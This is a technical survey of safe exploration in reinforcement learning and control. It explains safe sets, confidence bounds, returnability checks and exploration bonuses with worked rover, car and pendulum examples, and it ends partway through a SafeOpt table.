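# Exploration bonuses for safe learning control that enlarges a known safe set

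## What a safe set is and why a learner enlarges it

Safe exploration is the branch of control engineering and reinforcement learning that deals with machines that must learn by trial and error when a bad trial could do serious harm. In reinforcement learning, a decision-making program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more of it. Errors are harmless in a board game or a simulator, but a single error can destroy a real machine. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers medicine as well as robots. A therapist looking for the best stimulation pattern for a patient with a spinal cord injury has to try new patterns, and some of them may hurt. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) applies the same idea to a quadrotor, a small four-propeller aircraft. Engineers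 usually tune its flight controller on the real vehicle, where bad settings can wreck it.

In the approach that grew out of this work, the learner starts with a few behaviours that people already trust, tries only those, and uses the results to certify neighbouring behaviours as safe. The behaviours certified so far form the safe set, and adding to it is called expansion. The learner may perform poorly along the way, but it must never behave unsafely, even once. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call this asymmetry the crux of the subject.

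### Two things the learner cannot do without

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a rover collecting samples on Mars. Because the rover has no prior measurements of which ground is safe, no first move can count as safe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call the task "hopeless" unless the rover starts somewhere safe. Methods in this field therefore assume an initial safe set, or seed. For SafeMDP, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, the seed can be a single state if some action leads from that state back to itself. Engineers get seeds from simulators, demonstrations or knowledge of the machine.

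With only a seed, the learner can do no more than repeat what is already known to be safe. It also needs an assumption, usually smoothness, that lets it draw conclusions about untried spots from the tried ones. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Without such a limit, a rover that takes a reading every metre could still fall into a crack between two readings.

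The prior knowledge can also be an approximate model of the machine and a bound on the model's error, as in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026). That method requires at least one way of acting that stays safe under every version of the machine within the bound. In both cases, someone has to supply a number, L or the error bound, before learning begins, and the guarantees depend on that number being correct.

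### States, constraints and invariant sets

The state of a system is the list of quantities that matter for what happens next. For a car these might be position, heading and speed. An action (control engineers say input) is what the controller sets, such as steering and acceleration. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state x and an action u into the next state, usually with some disturbance w:

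x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t).

A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state. A constraint is a condition that the system must meet at all times, often written as g(x) ≥ h, where g measures safety and h is a threshold. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that must stay within a highway lane.

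The learner needs a control invariant set, which is a set of states in which a suitable controller can keep the system forever, because a system can meet the constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. For example, a car 4 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second has not hit anything, but if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop. If it cannot swerve, it will crash whatever the controller does. A control invariant set is robust if a controller can keep the system in it under every disturbance within a stated range. In the highway example, Koller and colleagues suggest using a small region of slow driving near the centre of the lane. They suggest a simple stabilising controller as the fallback policy, the cautious controller that takes over when continued exploration could become unsafe.

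Such sets are hard to compute for general systems, so *ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) builds its safe set from experience. The set contains the goal region and every state the system could pass through on its way there under an earlier controller, whatever the disturbance. It is invariant because the earlier controller keeps the system inside the set from each of those states.

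Their controller uses model predictive control (MPC). At each step it plans a short trajectory, carries out the beginning and plans again. Each plan has to end inside the safe set. The controller domain is the set of starting states from which such a plan exists. It is usually larger than the safe set because it includes any outside state from which the system can reach the safe set within the planning horizon. A larger safe set therefore gives a larger domain.

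Recursive feasibility is the guarantee that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Without this guarantee, a controller can follow a valid plan into a state where the planning problem has no solution. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the property as the agent not getting stuck.

### One name for three kinds of set

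Researchers use "safe set" to mean a set of states, policies or parameters, and what a guarantee means depends on which kind of set it refers to.

For Berkenkamp and colleagues, the members of the safe set are parameters, which are lists of controller settings. Each experiment is one flight with one list, and any certified list can come next because changing a number in software requires no travel. In SafeMDP, the members are states, and a rover can measure a place only by driving there. A state must therefore also be reachable by a safe route and have a safe way back to the known safe set. The next section explains how a learner secures the second requirement, called returnability.

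In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the members of the safe set are policies, and "safe" also has a different meaning. *ActSafe* uses a constrained Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions in which the learner maximises reward while keeping expected cost under a budget. If a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per episode, a policy that collides in one episode out of twenty counts as safe. This guarantee is much weaker than never leaving an invariant set, though both are called safety throughout learning.

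Some work uses both a set of policies and a set of states. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) enlarge a set of policies. A policy belongs to this set only if it satisfies every constraint and returns the system to an invariant set of states.

### Unknown ground or unknown steering

Methods also differ in what the learner does not know. In SafeMDP and in the rover problem of Murali and colleagues, the learner knows the dynamics but not the constraint, so the rover can predict exactly where each command will take it but not whether that place is safe. Shinde and colleagues relax the assumption about dynamics slightly by allowing an action to lead to one of several places, with probabilities known in advance.

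Koller and colleagues, As and colleagues, and Prajapat and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the lane markings are known but the car's response to the wheel is uncertain. This makes planning harder in two ways. Model errors accumulate along a predicted trajectory, so the region where the car might end up widens with every step. The learner also cannot reliably reach the state where a measurement would be most informative, because it has not yet learned how the car steers. Prajapat and colleagues make use of this second difficulty. If the car arrives where planned, the learner collects the informative measurement, and if it ends up somewhere else, the miss provides information about the dynamics.

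*ABC-LMPC* belongs to neither group because it assumes a known model and known constraints. It enlarges the region in which the controller has been shown to work.

### From measurements to bounds

Most of these methods need a statistical model that gives an estimate at every point together with a measure of how far to trust it. The standard choice is a Gaussian process. It treats the values of the unknown function at different points as jointly Gaussian random variables, and a function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the values at x and x′ go together. After a number of noisy measurements y, the mean and variance at a new point x are

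μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here K holds the kernel values between the measured points, k(x) holds those between x and the measured points, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. Suppose the kernel equals 1 at zero distance, the noise variance is 0.1, and the learner has taken one measurement. At a nearby point with a kernel value of 0.9, the standard deviation σ drops from 1 to about 0.51. At a distant point with a kernel value of 0.1, it drops only to about 0.995. σ measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. The second formula does not include the readings y, so for a fixed kernel a planner can calculate in advance how much a measurement will reduce σ.

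The confidence bounds lie β standard deviations below and above the mean. The lower bound is l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x), the upper bound is u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x), and the confidence width is the gap between them, 2βσ(x). Theorems give a β large enough that, with a chosen probability such as 99%, the bounds hold simultaneously at every point and every time. Sui and colleagues also intersect each new interval with the earlier ones, so the bounds can only tighten and the safe set never shrinks.

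The computation a Gaussian process requires grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a burden for a rover's onboard computer. Murali and colleagues instead use a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes constant time to update. This average has an error term, L times the averaging radius, that more data does not remove.

From these bounds, the learner can define two sets. The pessimistic set contains what is safe even in the worst case the data allow, and the learner may act only there. The optimistic set contains what is safe in the best case the data allow, so it shows where expansion is still possible. Similarly, when the dynamics are unknown, a policy is pessimistically safe if it is safe under every model that fits the data, and optimistically safe if it is safe under at least one.

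### A worked example on a line

A rover moves along a straight track. Position x is safe if g(x) ≥ 0, and g changes by at most 1 per metre. The stretch from 0 to 2 is already certified as safe, and readings at x = 2 show that g(2) is between 0.5 and 0.7.

At a distance d beyond x = 2, g has fallen by at most d, so it is still at least 0.5 − d. This is nonnegative when d is at most 0.5, so every point up to x = 2.5 is safe, although the rover has never been past 2. The general rule, which Sui and colleagues stated in 2015, certifies a new point x′ if some point x in the safe set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

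Now the rover drives to 2.5 and measures. Suppose the bounds there are 0.3 and 0.7. The same arithmetic moves the edge to 2.8. If the true value at 2.5 were 0.7, the edge could move to 3.2, so the stretch from 2.8 to 3.2 lies in the optimistic set but not in the pessimistic one. This makes 2.5 an expander, a point already certified as safe whose measurement could certify further points. The old position at x = 2 is no longer an expander, because even its most favourable value, 0.7, would certify only the ground up to 2.7, which is already certified.

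Another reading at x = 2 could still be worth taking, for instance to learn how much scientific value the spot has. That would be exploring within the safe set, while measuring at 2.5 in the hope of moving the edge is expanding it. An algorithm can be good at one and poor at the other.

Expansion also slows as it nears real danger. Suppose g falls by half a unit per metre from 0.5 at x = 2, so that the true edge is at x = 3. With perfect readings, the certified edge moves to 2.5, then 2.75, then 2.875, and each step covers half of the remaining distance. If the learner can determine g only to within 0.1 and must subtract that margin each time, the edge gets no further than 2.8. If safe ground resumes at x = 4, beyond a pit, the rover will never certify it from this side, so how far expansion can go depends on the seed as well as on the world. Prajapat and colleagues accept the same limit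 for policies, where a safe policy stays out of reach if the learner could get to it only through unsafe ones.

### What an exploration bonus does

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program that repeats whatever has earned the most reward so far may never find anything better. The exploration bonus addresses this problem, which is unrelated to safety, by adding to the task's reward an extra reward for going where the program has seldom been. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several ways to calculate the bonus, including making it proportional to the error in the program's prediction of the next state. Another method is to count how often each observation has occurred. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses a version in which the bonus for an observation that has already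 occurred N times is 1/√(N + 1), so the first occurrence earns 1 and the fourth earns 1/2.

Controllers that minimise a cost include the exploration bonus as a negative term. The exploration cost in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) is minus the sum of the model's standard deviations along the planned trajectory. Minimising it steers the plan through poorly known regions, while separate constraints handle safety. Methods in this field typically use the bonus to choose the experiment and a separate mechanism to keep it safe.

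But a bonus that never fades changes the problem the program is solving and may pull the final policy away from the best one. A bonus can also reward novelty that carries no information. Viteri and colleagues construct a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The machine also has a display that shows random digits and colours by a rule the program already knows, so watching it teaches the program nothing. At the start, the program can either keep the display running or choose an inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises their count-based bonus skips the inspection. They designed the machine to make the bonus fail, and they also give conditions under which such bonuses succeed.

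### Three aims that pull apart

An ordinary learner divides its effort between earning reward and gathering information. A safe learner must also spend effort enlarging the safe set, because the best policy may lie outside it. As and colleagues point out that standard exploration methods, which look for higher reward, do nothing specific to enlarge the set. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls this conflict the exploration–expansion dilemma. On the track, for example, the rover may have found a good sampling site at x = 1. It could return there, check a possibly better site at x = 0.5, or try to extend the safe set beyond its edge at x = 2.8, but each trip would mainly serve one of these purposes.

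*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the weaknesses of two extreme rules. A rule that only expands the safe set samples near the border until the set can grow no further, then keeps refining its estimate of the border before it samples the interior. A rule that only seeks the best point within the current set expands the set while the optimum might be near the border, but almost stops expanding it once that looks unlikely, even if a better point lies outside. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm by Sui and colleagues, is a compromise that pools the expanders with the points that might be optimal and measures whichever has the greatest confidence width.

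*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) places the end of expansion at the point where the safe zone can no longer grow and the model's uncertainty can no longer fall. A robot with one job may have no reason to enlarge its safe set that far, and much of the disagreement over the bonus is about how much of the safe set is worth knowing.

One approach, taken by As and colleagues, rewards uncertainty by sending the machine along the safe trajectories its model predicts least confidently. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, argue that most of what such exploration teaches is irrelevant to the task, and propose expanding the safe set only where a goal requires it. Information-theoretic methods score a measurement by what it reveals about the safety of points still in doubt, regardless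 of how novel the place where it is taken. Other methods explore while pursuing the task. Wendl and colleagues add a bonus to the task reward. Vignola and colleagues drop the bonus and require each policy to gather enough information, so a purely reward-seeking policy that already gathers enough is left unchanged.

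## How a learner makes sure it can return to safety

Suppose a rover driving across a plateau reaches a ledge above a small enclosed hollow. It can drop into the hollow without damage, but its wheels cannot climb back out. The ground there is flat and firm, so the rover can satisfy every constraint forever by staying still, whereas the car heading for a wall was bound to crash. The hollow is therefore a control invariant set, but it must be left out of the safe set because a rover that enters it can never explore anywhere else.

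Control invariance keeps a learner from violating safety constraints later, but the learner can still get stranded. To avoid that, it also needs returnability, a safe way back to the known safe set. It has to check for this before it moves, while it is still unsure of the ground ahead or its own dynamics.

### A set chance of getting home

Most exploration algorithms in reinforcement learning assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Under this assumption, every mistake is reversible. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that few physical systems are ergodic. For example, a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take off again.

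They replaced the assumption with a requirement on the learner. The rover leaves its home state under an exploration policy. At some random moment, the recall time, the experiment ends and the rover switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the rover reaches home) ≥ δ.

The probability accounts for chance events, the recall time and the learner's uncertainty about the dynamics. This uncertainty is represented as a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible worlds. The learner must rely on one return policy for all these worlds. Suppose the way home leads up in half of them and left in the other half. Every world has a way home, but a rover that cannot tell which world it is in has no return policy it can rely on.

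Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They replace the uncertain dynamics with their average and subtract a penalty wherever the dynamics are in doubt. The calculation then splits in two:

1. For every state s, find the best return policy and a lower bound v(s) on its chance of getting home.
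2. Find the exploration policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus, subject to

E[Σ γᵗ((1 − γ)v(sₜ) + γρ(sₜ, aₜ))] ≥ δ.

Here 1 − γ is the chance of a recall at each step, and ρ, which is zero or negative, is the penalty for uncertain dynamics. The bonus appears only in the second calculation, so the method works with almost any bonus.

The ledge example shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose the rover believes there is an 80% chance that the ledge is low enough to climb. If it drops down, its chance of getting home is 0.8, because trying again doesn't change whether the ledge is climbable. In the averaged model, though, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home. The penalty is −0.32 per attempt, and the averaged model has the rover making 1.25 attempts on average, so the lower bound on its chance of getting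 home is 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6. The bound thus doubles the risk from 20% to 40%, the same factor of two that Moldovan and Abbeel report from their grid world. As a result, the method will sometimes rule out a descent that meets the required safety level.

In that grid world every square has a height from 1 to 5. The explorer can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. An explorer without the safety constraint went greedily for the largest bonus and got stuck before it had seen the whole map. The safe explorer put off a descent that had no visible way back until it found a return route by exploring other squares. In randomly generated grids the constraint increased the share of squares explored, since a stranded explorer discovers nothing more.

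A simulated rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars gave the same result. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Over 15,000 steps, unconstrained exploration reduced the entropy of the height map (a measure of how uncertain the map is) by 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. The reduction was 7,680 with δ at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90, and 35,975 at 0.70. At δ = 1 the rover could not explore at all. A constraint based on the averaged dynamics without the penalty did as badly as no constraint, even with δ at 0.98.

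A level of 0.98 still allows a one-in-fifty chance of losing the rover. Turchetta and colleagues point out that the level applies to each iteration separately, so the risk over a long expedition can be higher. The constraint also slows planning. On a grid of 5,000 squares, planning a single step took about 6 seconds at 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds without the constraint.

### Checking the way back on a map

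SafeMDP avoids most of that computation by assuming that the rover's dynamics are known exactly. It can then search for a way back on a graph, using three operators. Let S be the current safe set.

- R_safe(S) contains S and every state that the Lipschitz rule certifies from measurements in S.
- R_reach(S) contains S and every state one move away from it.
- R_ret(R_safe(S), S) contains S and every certified state from which one move leads into S. Applying the operator again adds the states two moves away from S, and so on. R̄_ret is the set that remains once nothing more can join.

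The rover may visit only the states that pass all three tests:

R(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R̄_ret(R_safe(S), S).

Take a plateau with two known states, A and B, where the rover can drive both ways between them. From B it can drive to C, from C to D, and from D back to A. It can also drive both ways between D and E. From B it can also drop into the hollow L, where its only move is to stay put. Suppose the measurements have already certified all of these states as safe.

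| State | One move from {A, B}? | Certified way back | Joins the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | yes | C → D → A | in round 1 |
| D | no | D → A | in round 2 |
| E | no | E → D → A | in round 3 |
| L | yes | none | never |

C can join the safe set in the first round because D, which lies on its return path, is certified as safe, even though D is not yet in the set. If the measurements had left D's safety uncertain, C could not have joined either, even if C itself was known to be safe. In every round, L passes the safety and reachability tests but fails the return test.

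Turchetta and colleagues prove that the rover can drive from any state in the resulting set to any other over certified ground. It can therefore go wherever a measurement would be most useful, which in SafeMDP is the expander with the widest confidence interval. The whole run stays free of violations with a chosen probability. The rover also needs only a finite number of measurements to certify, up to a tolerance, everything it could safely reach and return from.

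The rule represents one-way terrain by assigning safety to moves as well as places. In the Mars experiment, the map treats the planet as flat, so every move leads to the neighbouring square, and the unknown safety function determines whether a move is too steep. Driving down into a crater then counts as safe, but no move back out is certified as safe.

The experiment shows that the learner needs both tests. On a simulated area of 120 by 70 metres, a version that checked slopes but not the way back soon reached a state with no safe route to its next target. Another version checked the way back but not the slopes. It seemed possible to return from every square on the flat map, so this version drove over the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP went round the crater and explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. The researchers had loosened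 the confidence bounds for these runs, so the result shows that the method can work in practice but does not test the theorem's bounds.

Moldovan and Abbeel argued against defining safety by sets of states. In one of their counter-examples, the same action is part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one, because the danger depends on how often the learner takes it. This objection does not apply when moves are deterministic, because whether the rover has a way back does not depend on how many times it has passed. However, a deterministic model cannot represent a rover that sometimes skids.

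### A controller that pulls the machine back

A learner balancing a pendulum has no map of discrete moves, and the pendulum cannot pause while the learner looks for a route back, so a controller that is already running has to return it to safety. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) build their safe set around the region of attraction of such a controller, which is a set of starting states from which the controller brings the system to a goal state without leaving the set.

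A learner can use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, to find a region from which it can return to the goal. For a mechanical system, energy is a natural choice for v. If the controller reduces v at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c other than the goal, the system stays within this set of states and moves towards the goal, so the set is a region of attraction.

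When the dynamics are uncertain, so is the next value of v. The learner therefore requires the upper confidence bound on that value to be below the current value. It checks this on a grid of states and requires an extra margin, proportional to the grid spacing, to cover the states between grid points.

Exploratory actions face a weaker test, which allows them to increase v as long as the system stays inside the region. Suppose the region is v ≤ 1 and the pendulum is at v = 0.6. An untried action that would take it somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9 is acceptable, because the controller can recover from any state in that range. If the range were 0.7 to 1.1, the learner would refuse the action, even if 0.9 were the most likely result. At the boundary, the learner falls back on the current controller. As data narrow the bounds, the learner can adjust the controller and enlarge its region. If an adjustment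 shrinks the region, the learner can return to the previous controller.

In simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues started with a pendulum model that had too low a mass and no friction. The controller based on this model could stabilise the pendulum only within a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

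The method needs more prior knowledge than SafeMDP. Someone has to supply a suitable Lyapunov function, Lipschitz constants and an initial controller that works near the goal. The grid also takes a lot of computation, because its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 cells per dimension, a pendulum described by angle and speed needs 10,000 cells, while a system with six state variables needs a trillion.

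The learner must also be able to reach the state where it will run its next experiment. The exploration theorem assumes that the system can get to any suitable state the learner picks in the region, but the fallback policy leads only to the goal. Wendl and colleagues say the method relies on manual resets at every time step. Berkenkamp and colleagues themselves note that unreachable parts of the state space limit any such scheme in practice. The fallback can keep the pendulum upright without resets, but the guarantee that exploration will eventually cover everything it could depends on being able to place the system in any chosen state.

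### Plans that end where the machine can stay

Model predictive control makes it possible to drop the grid and the Lyapunov function. The controller certifies one planned trajectory at a time, and the plan itself contains the way back. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, define the set of places that such plans can visit. For a starting set X_s, an end set X_e, a constraint set C and a time limit T, the reachable-returnable set is

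R_T(X_s, X_e, C) = {x(t′) : x(0) ∈ X_s, x(t) ∈ C for all t in [0, T], x(T) ∈ X_e},

where t′ is any time between 0 and T and x is any trajectory that the machine can follow. A point belongs to the set if it lies on some trajectory that starts in X_s, ends in X_e and never leaves C. The learner takes the pessimistic set for C. It never has to compute the whole reachable-returnable set, because a single suitable trajectory proves that the point it wants to measure belongs to it.

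The end set must be control invariant and lie inside the pessimistic set. It may grow as data arrive but never shrink, and the machine must be able to travel safely between any two points in it within a fixed time. A single state in which a vehicle stands still meets all of these conditions, and Prajapat and colleagues use such a state as the end set in their simulations.

Suppose a car has a 10-second plan. It will measure at a new spot after 4 seconds and be back in its parking space at the end. After the measurement the controller plans again, from where the car now is. Recursive feasibility requires that this new problem have a solution, and the proof constructs one from the old plan:

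1. Shift. Discard the 4 seconds already driven. The remaining 6 seconds lead back to the parking space.
2. Append. Add 4 seconds of the controller that keeps the car in the parking space. The plan is again 10 seconds long.
3. Check the shifted part. It was inside the pessimistic set before the measurement. New confidence intervals are always intersected with old ones, so that set can only have grown, and the route is still certified.
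4. Check the appended part. The end set is control invariant, has not shrunk and lies in the pessimistic set, so waiting there is safe.

The candidate may be a poor plan, but it exists, so the controller can search for a better one and fall back on the candidate if it finds none. The same argument applies after each new measurement and so covers the whole run, provided that a region certified as safe stays certified. For simplicity, Prajapat and colleagues used only the latest confidence bounds in their simulations, without intersecting them with earlier ones, so this step of the proof does not strictly apply to those simulations.

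Each measurement should be informative, with a confidence width of at least ε, but there may be no such point on any route back to the end set from the car's current position. The controller therefore treats this condition as a soft constraint and adds a penalty when it isn't met. In that case, the car follows its old plan back to the end set and can start again from any point there. This happened rarely in the simulations.

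The vehicle therefore needs a way back but does not always have to take it. In the basic version of the algorithm, it returns to the end set after every measurement. In the MPC version, it plans a return leg but usually replaces it with a new outward leg before using it. Prajapat and colleagues compared the versions in ten simulated environments, with four runs in each. All runs stayed safe and explored everything that could be explored safely, but the MPC version finished sooner because it replans from where it is.

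Like SafeMDP, the method assumes that the dynamics are known exactly, although they may now be nonlinear and continuous. It excludes any state from which returning to safety takes longer than the time limit T. The guarantee of full exploration also doesn't cover systems that cannot turn back near the edge of the known safe set.

### When the machine may slip on the way home

A rover on sand or ice can slip off a certified route, so it needs a way home from every place it might slip to, rather than a single planned path. Shinde and colleagues adapt the return operator of SafeMDP to these random moves.

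Let I be the set of states certified as safe. A state passes the one-step test if some action has a positive chance of reaching S and no chance of leaving I. Repeating the test adds states further away, as in SafeMDP. This first pass admits too many states, because an action may by chance lead to a state in I from which the learner cannot reach S. The operator therefore removes the states that failed, replaces I with the remaining states, and repeats the whole process until no more states are removed.

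A patch of ice lies one move from home. When the rover tries to drive home from the ice, it succeeds with probability 0.7 and slides into a hollow with probability 0.3. Beyond the ice is a ridge, and the only way off the ridge is across the ice. All of this ground is certified. In the first pass, the ice qualifies because the rover can reach home from it and every outcome is certified. The ridge qualifies because it leads to the ice. Only the hollow is removed. In the second pass, the ice fails because the rover could slide into the hollow, which is no longer acceptable, and the ridge fails because its only exit is the ice.

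If the slide instead leads back to the ridge, both states stay in the set. The rover tries again until it succeeds, which takes about 1.4 attempts (1/0.7) on average. The return is certain, but there is no fixed limit on how long it may take.

The outward journey needs a similar check. Before the rover heads for a new state, every place where the move could end, not just the intended destination, must belong to the returnable set. Shinde and colleagues call this safe stochastic arrival.

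Requiring bad outcomes to have probability zero makes the guarantee strong but limits where it can apply. In continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues model the randomness as Gaussian noise, which gives every region a nonzero probability, so no action could meet the requirement for a bounded set. Their stated reason for dropping the return guarantee there is that tracking such sets is too difficult. They check only that each move ends in a safe state with high probability, so the robot may get stuck. The return guarantee is also lost when a robot pushes several objects around on a table. The robot's safe set is then the intersection of one set for each object, and as the objects move, the intersection can lose states the robot needed to get back.

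### Handing over before the budget runs out

When dynamics are both random and unknown, requiring a guaranteed return to safety would rule out almost all exploration. SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, works in a constrained Markov decision process and requires only that the expected cost, discounted by a factor γ per step, stay within a budget d.

The learner has a fallback policy, obtained from a simulator or from old data, that meets the budget from the starting states under every model the learner initially considers possible. Before carrying out an exploratory action a in state s at time t, it computes

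Φ = (discounted cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s, a).

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the machine takes this action and then follows the fallback policy from then on. It sums the costs that the average model predicts, plus a penalty at each step proportional to the model's epistemic uncertainty. If Φ < d, the machine takes the exploratory action; otherwise, it follows the fallback policy.

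Suppose the budget is 5, γ is 0.9, and the machine has used 2 units after five steps, so γ⁵ ≈ 0.59. For one action, the model predicts a further cost of 3 and the uncertainty penalty adds 1. Then Φ = 2 + 0.59 × 4 ≈ 4.4, which is within the budget, so the action goes ahead. Another action has the same predicted cost, but its route runs through less familiar states, so the penalty is 3. Then Φ = 2 + 0.59 × 6 ≈ 5.5, which exceeds the budget, and the fallback policy takes over. If later data reduce this penalty to 1, the action will pass. The set of usable policies therefore grows, although the learner never represents it explicitly.

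The safety theorem is proved by induction over time steps. The proof assumes that following the fallback policy from the start keeps the expected total within d. The learner accepts an exploratory action only if the test confirms that switching to the fallback policy afterwards would still keep the expected total within d. The limit therefore holds whenever the handover comes. The proof requires the handover to be final for that episode, because a machine that switched back and forth could add amounts to the total that the estimate Q does not include.

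The theorem also sets the size of the uncertainty penalty, which is large. One of its factors is γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n), where n is the number of state variables. For γ = 0.99 and four variables, this factor alone is 297. A learner that used the full penalty would hand over control early until its model was very accurate.

The rule does not require the machine to return to where it came from. If sitting in the hollow incurs no cost, SOOPER may send the rover there, because the rest of the episode fits the budget. A designer who wants to avoid losing the rover has to assign a cost to that outcome. In the theory, each episode starts from a fresh initial state, so being stranded at the end of one episode does not affect the next.

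### Every run or the average run

The guarantees differ between these methods. SafeMDP and the MPC scheme of Prajapat and colleagues guarantee that, with a probability such as 99%, no state on the trajectory violates the constraint. The remaining 1% accounts only for the possibility that the confidence bounds are wrong, so no violation can occur if they are right.

In SOOPER, the same kind of probability applies to the model's accuracy, but even with an accurate model, the guarantee limits only the average cost, as in *ActSafe*. The switching rule adds some protection within a single episode by counting the cost already incurred and keeping it below d while exploration continues. The total can exceed d only after the fallback policy takes over, if bad luck makes that policy incur more cost than expected. A limit on the average may be enough when cost measures wear or wasted energy, but a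 single bad episode matters more than the average when cost means hitting a person. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability constraints on particular states to future work.

A budget can also apply to every individual run. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, turn a total budget into a limit for each step that depends on how much has already been used. Without discounting, a learner with a budget of 1 that has used 0.3 may use at most 0.7 on its next action. The formulation deliberately excludes constraints on expected cost.

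### Assuming a way out of every state

When limits apply to each step separately, a learner can obey every limit so far and still reach a state where no action obeys the next one. MASE, the algorithm of Wachi and colleagues, avoids this by assuming that the learner has an emergency stop in every state that returns it to the initial state with certainty. The learner may use the stop only when it cannot certify any ordinary action as safe.

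The learner ends an episode before it violates the cost limit. At each step, it lists the actions whose cost stays within the limit even at the upper confidence bound. If the list for the next state is empty, the episode ends, and the action that led there receives a penalty of c/Γ, where c is a constant and Γ is the smallest uncertainty about the cost of any action in that state. With c = 1, the penalty is 2 at an uncertainty of 0.5 and 100 at an uncertainty of 0.01. The penalty is smaller when uncertainty is high because many stops early in training are false alarms caused by ignorance, and the learner should not come to avoid those states permanently. As its estimates improve, it recalculates the penalties in its stored experience.

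This arrangement lets the designer use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to pursue the reward, without searching for a way back. Wendl and colleagues object that the emergency stop is a restrictive assumption, because it can in effect "stop time" at any state. Once the car heading for the wall is too close to stop, it has no safe actions left, even though it has not yet violated any constraint. MASE would then call the emergency stop, but no such stop exists for a car. In Moldovan and Abbeel's terms, the assumption makes every environment ergodic, so the learner can always return.

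The assumption is reasonable for a slow robot arm with an engineer standing by. Wachi and colleagues defend it by arguing that asking for human help is usually better than having an accident, but they concede that the help may cost too much in a hazardous place. The learner would then need its own policy for returning to the start, which they leave to future work. SOOPER can do without a rescue during an episode, but someone still has to return the machine to a starting state between episodes. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single unbroken run as an open problem.

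## The case for sampling where uncertainty is greatest

A guarantee of return determines which places a rover may visit next, but the rover still needs a rule for choosing among them. The oldest rule in this field is to measure where uncertainty is greatest, either anywhere in the safe set or along its edge, until no measurement could certify any new places as safe.

The main argument for this answer is completeness. Suppose the rover on the track is looking for good sampling sites and has certified the ground from 0 to 2. A site at x = 1 is known to be worth 5 points, and the ground near x = 2 is known to be worth about 1. A site worth 10 lies at x = 2.7, on uncertified ground. A rover that goes only where it expects the most reward won't visit the edge, so it never certifies 2.7 or finds the better site. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is to assume that rewards are high where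 they are uncertain. That doesn't help here, because the rover can act on this assumption only in places it may already visit, and the value of the ground near the edge is already known. A rover that keeps reducing its uncertainty about safety will reach 2.7 whatever the rewards are, as long as it can certify the ground in between.

### Measuring at the edge

SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm by Sui and colleagues, already contains most of the idea. In a tuning problem, suppose a setting is safe if its performance is at least 0, performance changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between settings, and the learner has certified these three:

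| Setting | Bounds on performance | Width | Nearest uncertified setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 to 2.6 | 0.6 | 3 units away |
| B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 units away |
| C | 1.0 to 1.9 | 0.9 | 3 units away |

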